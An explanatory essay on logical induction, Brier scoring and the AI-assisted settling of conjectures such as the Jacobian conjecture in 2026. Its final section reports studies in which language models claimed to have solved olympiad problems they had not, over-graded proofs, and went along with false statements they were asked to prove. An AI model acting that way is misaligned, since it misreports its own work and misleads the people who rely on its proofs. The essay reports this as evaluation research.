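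Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture. The net cost is 4 × $0.90 − 3 × $0.05 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the prover establishes that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the three it sold of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" are worth nothing. The trader owes a dollar if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so it is ahead by $0.53 in that case and $1.53 otherwise. Both figures are plausible values of its net worth, because the prover has not ruled out either case.

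A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days, has no upper limit but never falls below some fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, the prover proves it on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it can lose. From day 10 every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and thereby exploits the market. If the market had corrected the price after a thousand days, the trader would have made about $500, and the market could still have met the criterion.

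Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose the prover establishes that at least one of two statements is true, but never which. If shares in the two statements sell for 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible outcome. This partly answers the worry that a bet on an undecidable statement means nothing because it never pays out, since the statement's price still has to fit with the prices of related ones. MacFie is stricter and leaves out problems that no algorithm can decide.

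### How an algorithm can meet the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion for any prover of this kind. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and on day *n* simulate the first *n* of them.
2. Run copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Shrink any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget.
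3. Combine the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. With these weights the firm can never lose more than $2.
4. Search for prices at which the firm's orders for the day can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, however the statements turn out.

Step 4 is easiest to see with one statement and two traders. One trader values the statement at 70 cents and orders 2 × (0.7 − price) shares. The other values it at 40 cents and orders 0.4 − price shares, where a negative number means a sale. At 60 cents the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. These orders cancel, so the firm as a whole gains nothing.

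When there are many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of each statement the firm would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between zero and a dollar. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only statements priced at a dollar and sells only statements priced at zero, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one that is close enough.

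Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm would contain a copy of it with a large enough budget. That copy's contribution to the firm's profits would grow without limit, while the other copies could lose at most $2 between them, so the firm's total gain would also grow without limit. Because that gain stays below $1, no trader in the firm can exploit the market.

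### Betting on distant digits of π

The traders don't need to know any number theory for the prices to become sensible. One example is claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7", where the digits are so distant that the market prices each claim before the prover settles it.

In a simplified market, ten new claims come up each day, exactly one of which is true, and the prover settles them overnight. One trader values every claim at 10 cents and another at 50 cents. Both start with a dollar, and each trader's order equals its money times the difference between its valuation and the price.

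On day 1 the price that balances their orders is 30 cents. The 50-cent trader buys 0.2 shares of each claim, for 60 cents in total, and the one true claim pays it 20 cents. It loses 40 cents to the other trader, so it has less influence on the price on day 2.

| Day | Money of the 10-cent trader | Money of the 50-cent trader | Price of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 30.0¢ |
| 2 | $1.40 | $0.60 | 22.0¢ |
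| 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 18.0¢ |
| 4 | $1.70 | $0.30 | 15.9¢ |
| 10 | $1.88 | $0.12 | 12.4¢ |
| 100 | $1.99 | $0.01 | 10.2¢ |

The real algorithm caps orders instead of scaling them with wealth, and its traders may wait a very long time to learn a digit, but a trader that keeps overpaying still runs out of money.

Now suppose a third trader has a quick rule that picks out half of the claims, and none of them ever turns out to be true. It sells those claims at about 10 cents and never has to pay. As it gets richer, their price falls towards zero, and the price of the rest rises towards 20 cents. Once the prover has settled a claim about a particular digit, traders can profit from any wrong price without risk, so the price of that claim goes to 0 or 1.

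The general theorem concerns claims that a program can list quickly, one for each day, and that the prover eventually settles. Suppose a fraction *p* of them are true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, picks out an endless series of them with a different fraction. Then the price of the *n*-th claim on day *n* tends to *p*. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, so the 10% depends on assuming that they are. Still, the theorem gives a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.6, which merely relaxing the laws of probability could not do, because someone who keeps offering 60 cents for such claims will lose money without limit.

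### What the theorems guarantee

The price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat this forever.

The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices of theorems go to 1, prices of refutable statements go to 0, and if *A* implies *B*, the limit for *A* is no higher than the limit for *B*. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The price can't go to 0 because a trader could then buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on as the price fell. The trader would own an unlimited number of shares for a total of one dollar, and the prover would never rule out that each was worth a dollar.

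These results about the limit are not very impressive by themselves, because a program could get every theorem right in the end by giving each statement a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turned up. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a series of statements, all of them theorems, the price of the *n*-th statement on day *n* tends to 1, however long its proof is.

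For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. If the run for input *n* takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> days, the proof for input 30 alone takes nearly three million years. Yet for every *n* past some point, the market's price on day *n* for "the *n*-th output is 0, 1 or 2" is nearly 1. The separate prices for "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also add up to nearly 1, even while nobody knows which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

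The calibration theorem applies to a quickly listed series of statements that the prover eventually settles. If the market prices infinitely many of them at around 80% on their day, and the fraction of those that are true approaches a limit, that limit is around 80%. If the fraction has no limit, it still returns to about 80% again and again, but it can be far off in between.

This exception is reasonable. Suppose a billion statements in a row are all true if one distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. The right credence in each is 50%, but the outcomes will all turn out the same. A further theorem guarantees that the average error goes to zero when a fast program can determine each outcome before the next forecast is due.

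The theorems also apply to the consistency of the axioms, which deductivists have trouble justifying. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, and for large enough *n*, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms. The same holds for stronger systems such as set theory. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the unrestricted claim that it is consistent, so the theorems guarantee only that the claim's price converges to a limit between 0 and 1.

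### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A program computes the market's prices, so the market must also price mathematical statements about those prices. Some of these statements look paradoxical. For example, let *S* be the statement "the price of *S* on day *n* is below 80 cents". If that price is 70 cents, *S* is true and traders should buy it, but if it is 90 cents, *S* is false and they should sell.

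If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance their orders. But their orders must change continuously with the price, so a balancing price exists. As *n* grows, this price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

A logical inductor's price for a statement today is also approximately its expected price on a chosen later day. If the expected price for tomorrow were higher, today's price would already have risen. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for a reasoner to trust its future beliefs. A reasoner could have credence 0.5 in *A* and be certain that tomorrow it will compute the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected future credence would still be 0.5.

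Their self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, on the supposition that its later credence in a statement will be above 95%, a logical inductor's credence today is at least 95%, even if its credence without that supposition is low. The supposition can specify the future price only to a limited precision, because of statements like *S*. If we could suppose with full precision that tomorrow's price of *S* will be 80 cents or more, *S* would be false under that supposition, and today's credence in it should be 0. Like the others, the theorem holds approximately, for large *n*.

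This is more self-trust than purely deductive systems can have, since by Löb's theorem no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove that whatever it proves is true. But this self-trust is not evidence that the later beliefs are good. The self-trust theorem follows from the logical induction criterion, so it doesn't apply to a program that fails to meet the criterion.

### The Benford test

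Before they developed the market, Scott Garrabrant and some of the same researchers pursued a more modest goal. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) considers the numbers 3 ↑<sup>*n*</sup> 3, where each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow gives 3³ = 27. Two give 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion. Three give a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

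Every number 3 ↑<sup>*n*</sup> 3 is a power of 3. The first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀ 2 of them, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1. The natural credence that 3 ↑<sup>*n*</sup> 3 begins with a 1 when *n* is large is therefore about 0.301. A method passes the Benford test if its credence tends to log₁₀ 2 within a fixed limit on running time. A programmer could pass this test by writing the number into the code, so the general test requires the right credence for every series of statements that is indistinguishable from flips of a biased coin.

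Every statement belongs to many classes with different proportions of truths, which was also a difficulty for Gowers and MacFie. The 2015 algorithm handles this by having short programs compete. For each possible credence, one program picks out a class of statements on which the credence seems wrong. Another narrows that class to look for a part where the credence fits the settled cases. The algorithm penalizes longer programs and chooses the credence that does best against its strongest challenger. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the general test.

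They left open whether any method could both pass the test and settle on coherent credences for statements that the axioms don't decide. Logical induction does both in its own setting of daily prices. It also learns how different series of statements are related, which the test does not require.

### Gaifman, and the order of proofs

A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent in the sense that the logician Haim Gaifman defined in 1964. His *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) deals with reasoners who can't follow every implication. Their probabilities apply to a limited set of statements and have to respect only the logical relations that the reasoner can establish within that set. Such a reasoner can therefore have a credence of 0.1 that a digit it hasn't computed takes a particular value. A logical inductor instead prices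 every statement, possibly very badly at first, and depends on the traders to find the logical relations.

Limited reasoners can also be manipulated through the order in which they see proofs, a danger that neither Gaifman's limits nor the Benford test addresses. Abram Demski, a co-author of the Benford paper, showed this for a Bayesian program that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and conditions on each theorem it sees. An adversary who chooses the order of proofs can push the program's credence in an undecided statement *A* as low or as high as they like, as often as they like, by showing it only true theorems.

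Learning only that *A* implies *B* lowers the credence in *A*, as in the discussion of old evidence, because it multiplies the odds on *A* by the credence in *B* given *A*. If that credence is 1/2, even odds become 1 to 2, and ten theorems of this kind reduce them to 1 to 1,024. Theorems of the form "if *A* is false, then *C*" raise the odds.

The adversary can always find a theorem *B* to which the Bayesian gives a credence of at most 1/2 given *A*. Otherwise, the Bayesian would give every theorem a credence above 1/2 given *A*, and therefore every refutable statement a credence below 1/2. Its credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable statements, which logicians have proved no program can do. Since *B* is a theorem, "*A* implies *B*" is also a theorem.

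*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's answer. The reasoner imagines that someone draws statements at random, with a fixed weight for each, and announces every one that doesn't contradict the earlier announcements. When a proof of *X* arrives, the reasoner conditions on *X* having been the next announcement, not only on *X* being true. Its credence in *A* is the probability that *A* will be announced at some point. Unless the announcements so far rule *A* out, the chance that *A* comes next is at least *A*'s weight. If *A* and its negation each have weight 0.01, the credence in *A* stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until a proof decides *A*, and it converges over time.

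Eisenstat's reasoner is still a Bayesian, so his answer shows that the problem was how the reasoner described its evidence, not Bayesian updating itself. But the weights are arbitrary, and the credence can still be manipulated widely, between 0.01 and 0.99, before it settles. With a logical inductor, the price of *A* converges if a program could produce the prover's order, because a trader could otherwise profit from the endless swings. Here too, an adversary may be able to cause many large swings first.

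### What logical induction leaves open about a single conjecture

Garrabrant and colleagues began by asking how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Their criterion doesn't determine this, or how much the check up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> should raise confidence in Goldbach's conjecture.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a logical inductor learns to expect each new even number to be a sum of two primes. Its price for the conjecture itself goes to 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture and to 0 if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true but unprovable from those axioms, the price converges to a value between 0 and 1, however many cases the prover confirms. Gaifman wanted credence in a general claim to approach certainty as the reasoner saw all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can do this for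 every such claim and also be coherent in the limit. Logical induction therefore supports enumerative induction about the next case much more strongly than about all cases.

Even for provable statements, the theorems don't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 and left every other day alone, it would still meet the criterion. Its prices could be absurd on any finite number of days. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 100%. If a program could compute, for each theorem, a day after which the price stays above any chosen level below 100%, we could use it to decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which is impossible for systems that include basic arithmetic.

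The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It simulates more traders every day and finds prices by trying one list after another. Nobody can direct its computation toward a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which resembles practical methods that combine many forecasters. They suggest trying a market with a few very fast traders in one limited area of mathematics, and say that whether this would work is an empirical question.

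MacFie's approach is easier to apply to real forecasts. MacFie notes that asymptotic standards don't depend on any finite set of questions. A scoring rule, however, can grade credences on such a set. A common rule squares the difference between the credence and the truth value, so lower scores are better. On claims that uncomputed digits of π are 7s, a constant credence of 0.1 scores 0.09 on average, 0.5 scores 0.25, and 0.6 scores 0.34. MacFie suggests drawing the set from a distribution that reflects the questions mathematicians meet in practice. If we graded methods by their worst case instead, the best available method for any problem the reasoner couldn't solve exactly would be a credence of 1/2 in everything.

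## How confident beliefs fared when conjectures were settled

Weather forecasters call this squared difference the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse. If you think a claim is 70% likely, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if you say 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if you say 0.9.

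We can score people on the conjectures settled in 2026 only if they wrote down their credences beforehand, and few did. Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance, "very much as a non-expert", so his squared error after the proof of November 2026 is at most 0.01. Other sources describe opinion without giving probabilities. Improbable Research's *How Mathematicians wonder* (2012) quotes Ricardo Pérez Marco, who saw "an overwhelming opinion in favor" of the hypothesis in 2011. On the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, *watching over the zeroes* (2018) pointed out that not everyone believed it and that most papers were cautious.

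### Five more conjectures

In the 1970s several mathematicians proposed the cycle double cover conjecture. It says that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected whichever single line you remove, you can choose loops in it so that every line is on exactly two of them. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July.

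The evidence beforehand included proofs of many special cases. In one, three lines meet at every point, and the lines can be coloured red, blue and green so that all three colours meet at each point. The red and blue lines together form loops, as do the red and green lines, and the blue and green lines. Every line is in exactly two of these three groups, so the loops are a double cover. Mathematicians call the difficult networks, which have no such colouring, snarks. Brinkmann, Goedgebeur and colleagues listed every snark with up to 36 points in *Generation and Properties of Snarks* (2013). They used the list to refute eight published conjectures about networks with three lines at each point, but it contained no counterexample to this one. Because the list had counterexamples to eight similar conjectures, the lack of one here is stronger evidence than the list's size alone suggests.

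Experts seem to have been right that the conjecture was true but wrong about how hard it was to prove. Noga Alon of Princeton told Howlett that the proof was surprisingly short. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested that people avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation can sustain itself.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved local smoothing, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had already proved it for waves in two dimensions. Local smoothing also implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved that conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Pólya would have counted both results as support. There seems to be no record of the odds specialists gave local smoothing.

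The other three conjectures were false. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture concerns a depot that sends shipments of different sizes through a network. Planning the deliveries is easy if we may split a shipment between several routes. Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved that we can convert any such plan into one that sends each shipment by a single route, without increasing any link's load by more than the size of the largest shipment. They conjectured that we could also do this without raising the total cost. For planar networks, which we can draw without any links crossing, other researchers had proved only a weaker version, in which a link's load may grow by up to twice the size of the largest shipment. Nikitas (2026) reports in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, an article for HuffPost Greece, that Dmitry Rybin had spent many weeks on the problem before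 he gave it to GPT-5.6 Pro, which found a counterexample in about five and a half hours. Nikitas doesn't mention what anyone believed beforehand.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if we place *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than any power of *n* with an exponent above 1. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and for eighty years nobody found an arrangement that did much better. But the best proved upper limit was about *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, which didn't rule out a much better arrangement. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released its counterexample in May 2026. Belief in the conjecture had rested mostly on failed attempts to refute it, and the successful attempt drew on a different field.

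Failed refutations also misled people about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI refuted in December 2026. Topologists had long known of a family of possible counterexamples, the Cappell–Shaneson spheres. Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Scott Morrison and Kevin Walker were preparing to test some of them when Selman Akbulut proved that these were all ordinary spheres. In *Man and Machine Thinking about the Smooth 4-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (2010), they wrote that Akbulut's work made the conjecture "seem more plausible". By Bayes's theorem, they were right to become more confident. But Akbulut had eliminated only one source of counterexamples, so the increase should have been small unless there was reason to expect a counterexample in that family.

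### The map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three variables sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point whose three coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The variables can be complex numbers. The map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from the polynomials' derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near a point, with a minus sign if the map reverses orientation. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it has an inverse near that point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that it does, for any number of variables.

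Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 19 July 2026. He had found it with Claude Fable 5 after Akhil Mathew, another mathematician, raised the question. Terence Tao wrote it out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

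*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map sends three different points to (2, 6, 0). At (1, 0, 2), *xy* = 0, so *P* = 2, *Q* = 3 × 2 = 6 and *R* = 2 − 2 = 0. At (0, 6, −142), *xy* is again 0, so *P* = −142 + 36 × 4 = 2, *Q* = 6 and *R* = 0. The third point is (−1, 3, 11). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (2, 6, 0) back to all three points.

The determinant takes more work. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, builds the map in stages, so that we can multiply the factors by which the stages stretch volume. Let *u* = 1 + *xy*, *g* = 2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z* and *w* = *gu*. Expanding the brackets shows that

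*R* = *gx*, *QR* = 4*w* − 3*w*² + 2*g*, and *PR*² = *w*² − *w*³ + *gw*.

1. Going from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *u*, *g*) multiplies volume by −*x*³.
2. Replacing *u* by *w* = *gu* multiplies it by *g*.
3. Going from (*x*, *w*, *g*) to (*R*, *QR*, *PR*²) multiplies it by *g* × [*w*(4 − 6*w*) − 2(2*w* − 3*w*² + *g*)]. The terms in *w* cancel and leave −2*g*².
4. Dividing *QR* by *R* and *PR*² by *R*² multiplies it by 1/*R*³, which is 1/(*g*³*x*³).

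The product is 2. These steps give the coordinates in the order (*R*, *Q*, *P*), and swapping *R* with *P* changes the sign, so the determinant is −2. The last step fails where *g* or *x* is zero, but the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 everywhere else, it must equal −2 there too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the counterexample with the proof-checking software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

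Tao explains why the map merges points. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. So, apart from rescaling, three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the linear polynomial's root isn't also a root of the quadratic, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and we can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. Multiplication therefore never merges two such pairs that are close together, again apart from rescaling. Each pair has five coefficients, and two well-chosen conditions reduce these to three free coordinates. In these coordinates, multiplication is essentially Alpöge's map.

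Without this explanation, the example looks like an outrageous coincidence. The determinant of a map of degree seven could have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Someone who presumed the equations were unrelated would have concluded there was no solution. That argument was already suspect, because the map that adds *x*<sup>7</sup> to *y* and leaves *x* and *z* alone has degree seven and satisfies all 1,329 equations. This map is invertible, since we can subtract *x*<sup>7</sup> again. The case supports Gowers's principle that such coincidences have reasons. David Speyer published a geometric explanation within four days, although Tao still had no completely satisfying reason why the reduction to three coordinates works.

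### What 87 years of failed attempts were worth

After the refutation, some accounts described the conjecture as a shared belief overturned by a machine. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), wrote that everyone had believed the conjecture because it was so intuitive. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defined a conjecture as something mathematicians believe to be true.

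People who wrote about the conjecture before 2026 were much more doubtful. In his 1997 survey *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, Arno van den Essen thought the evidence suggested it was false. He recalled in *Rondom het Jacobivermoeden* (2004) that a failed attempt at a proof, which always ended up one minus sign short, made him doubt it further. A 2015 book quoted on Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page reported that people widely believed the two-variable case but suspected that the conjecture failed in higher dimensions. Before the refutation, Wikipedia's *Jacobian conjecture* article stated that there was no compelling reason to believe the conjecture and no compelling evidence for those suspicions either.

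Much of this doubt came from analogy. The Markus–Yamabe conjecture, about when a system of differential equations always settles to rest, is true in two dimensions and false in three or more. The conjecture that every invertible polynomial map is a combination of certain elementary ones is also true in dimension two and false in dimension three. Van den Essen relied most on the cancellation problem, which has the same algebraic form as the Jacobian conjecture and which he expected to fail in high dimensions. In 1994 Sergey Pinchuk came close to a counterexample with a polynomial map of the real plane that sends (1, 0) and (−1, −2) to the same point, although its determinant is positive everywhere. The determinant isn't constant, so the map left Keller's question open, but Gao calls it "an early warning". Pólya's rule for analogies gave the right guidance here. The two-variable case was still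 open when Gao revised the paper in November 2026.

The long failure to find a counterexample was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A good deal of the effort went into proofs instead. Beniamino Segre published three wrong ones and Wolfgang Gröbner another. Those who checked cases had to pick ones they could handle:

- Stuart Wang proved the conjecture in 1980 for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables.
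- T. T. Moh proved it in 1983 for two variables and degrees up to 100.
- David Wright and Engelbert Hubbers proved it in the 1990s for maps that add only cubic terms to each variable, in three and four variables. Hubbers needed a powerful computer.

All of these results still stand, but none of them covers a map with three variables and degree seven. Cubic maps were worth studying because other mathematicians had proved that if the conjecture failed at all, it failed for a map of that form. But converting a counterexample to that form may add many variables, and the cubic counterexamples obtained from Alpöge's map all have at least five.

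As before, *s* is the chance that the search would have found a counterexample if there was one. After 87 years, someone who started at 0.5 would have ended up at 0.91 if they thought *s* was 0.9, but only at 0.53 if they thought it was 0.1. We can infer little about *s* from the number of years, because it depends on where people looked.

Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, shows how easily the counterexample could have been found in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials, because composing it with the inverse would then factor a single variable. He therefore looks for a map that has a constant determinant and a coordinate that factors. He takes *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, which is *x* times another polynomial, as one coordinate and assumes that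 the other two are linear in *z*. He then makes the simplest choice at every step until only one unknown number λ is left, which must satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The only solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map up to a rescaling of the coordinates.

He already knew that an example existed and that one of its coordinates factored, so this doesn't prove that the search would have been easy in 1985, but it does suggest why experts missed it. The simplest two-variable polynomial of this kind is *x* + *x*²*y*, and a theorem from 1955 shows that it can't be part of a counterexample in two variables. Van den Essen had assumed it was "too much to hope for" that it could be part of a counterexample in three variables, but it can be.

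### Why seven outcomes can't establish calibration

Three of these seven conjectures turned out true and four false. Someone who had given each a probability of 0.9 would have an average Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from giving each 0.5. This doesn't show that mathematicians are overconfident.

One reason is that seven conjectures are too few. Suppose one person gives 0.9 to each of seven independent conjectures, another gives 0.7, and all seven turn out to be true. The chance of this is 0.48 if the first person's credences are right and 0.08 if the second's are, so the result favours the first by only about 6 to 1. With 100 claims at 0.9, a calibrated person expects about 90 to be true, give or take 3, which is enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.8. The claims also have to be independent. The Riemann hypothesis, its generalised version and the weaker "quasi" version were all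 settled as true in 2026, but the generalised one implies the other two, so together they count as little more than one success.

A more serious problem is how conjectures get into the sample. A false conjecture with a small counterexample is usually refuted before it can become famous, and the famous conjectures that AI systems could settle in 2026 may not be typical either. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers noticed, apparently before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the most celebrated results from language models were almost all counterexamples. The models also proved general statements, but their best proofs weren't as good as their best refutations.

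This kind of selection can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose a mathematician assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 conjectures, 80 of which are true. Within a year, AI systems refute 30% of the false ones but prove only 5% of the true ones, so ten conjectures are settled and six of them are false. Judged on those ten, the mathematician seems badly overconfident, even though the probabilities are perfectly calibrated across all 100.

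Polls could help if they ask respondents for their credences. William Gasarch has polled computer scientists about P versus NP three times. The share who thought P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. These figures measure how many people agreed, not how confident they were. A poll could show 100% support for P ≠ NP even if every respondent gave it only a 60% chance.

### Larger sets

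We can avoid some selection bias by fixing a list of questions in advance. Thomas Bloom's online database lists more than a thousand Erdős problems and labels many of the settled ones as proved or disproved. Counting these labels gives a base rate, but "disproved" may mean only that the answer was no, because Erdős often asked "Is it true that…?" without revealing which answer he expected. The count is also still subject to selection, since the settled problems are the ones that people or machines could solve. A better use of the database would be to record a credence for every open problem today and score those credences as the problems are settled.

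It is also hard to get a base rate from the results that AI companies announce. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released ten results on 1 August 2026 and hundreds of papers on 6 October. To estimate how often conjectures are true from these releases, we would need to know which conjectures the models tried and failed to settle, and whether they were looking for a proof or a counterexample.

Selection disappears if somebody settles every question on the list. Tao and a large group of collaborators did this in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025). They took the 4,694 simplest laws that an operation on pairs of elements can obey, such as *xy* = *yx*, and determined for every ordered pair of laws whether the first implies the second. They settled all of these roughly 22 million questions with proofs checked in Lean, and about 37% of the implications were true. Someone who knew only this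 base rate would give 0.37 every time and get a Brier score of about 0.23, so a forecaster with any real insight should do better. But good calibration on these questions would be only weak evidence of good calibration on the twin prime conjecture, because most of them are much easier than a famous conjecture and nobody chose them for being plausible.

### How well language models judge mathematical statements

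A language model that settles a conjecture may not have judged it well beforehand. Nikitas reports that Rybin first asked the model for a structured counterexample, then used three more prompts only to urge it to continue. Mathew's question to Alpöge was also about a counterexample, so in both cases a person had chosen which answer to look for.

Unless prompted otherwise, models may give too much weight to a problem's reputation. Howlett reports that, in mathematicians' experience, models try to avoid looking for a new proof by citing earlier failures. In its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Treating every famous failure as strong evidence repeats the mistake of estimating *s* from the number of years.

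In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested more directly whether models can tell good mathematics from bad. They gave several models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the proofs. Most models earned less than 5% of the points, and the best earned about a quarter, but all of them consistently claimed to have solved the problems. When the researchers had models mark the proofs, the models awarded up to 20 times as many points as the experts did.

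*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asked models to state their confidence in each answer to a test of expert questions from many fields, the largest of which was mathematics. The models in the original study answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. This gap exaggerates their overconfidence, because the exam includes only questions that leading models had failed. A model that was perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions chosen this way, like the mathematician with 100 conjectures.

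In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev took problems from 2025 competitions, used a language model to change them into plausible but false statements, and had an expert review the results. They then asked models to prove the false statements, and used another model to judge whether each answer went along with the error or caught it. GPT-5 performed best, but still went along with the false statements 29% of the time.

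That figure limits how much we can learn when such a model offers a proof. Even if the model always offered one for true statements, an offer would multiply the odds that a statement is true by only 1/0.29, or about 3.4, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.78. This weakness doesn't matter if the model produces a formal proof that a checker accepts, as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the original one. But an unproved conjecture has no proof to check, so we have only the model's opinion.

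Models have improved a great deal since these tests. The ones that scored less than 5% on the Olympiad were several generations older than those that settled conjectures in 2026. Getting better at proving theorems should also make models better at spotting false claims, but it doesn't guarantee sensible credences about statements they can neither prove nor refute.

A model's knowledge can also be out of date. In July 2026, after the refutation, Cook asked Claude about the Jacobian conjecture for *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. Claude replied that mathematicians were divided about it, which fits what they had written, but also that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data ended before the refutation. A model without access to the news should therefore say how likely a statement is to be true and how likely it is that someone has settled the question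 since its training data ended.

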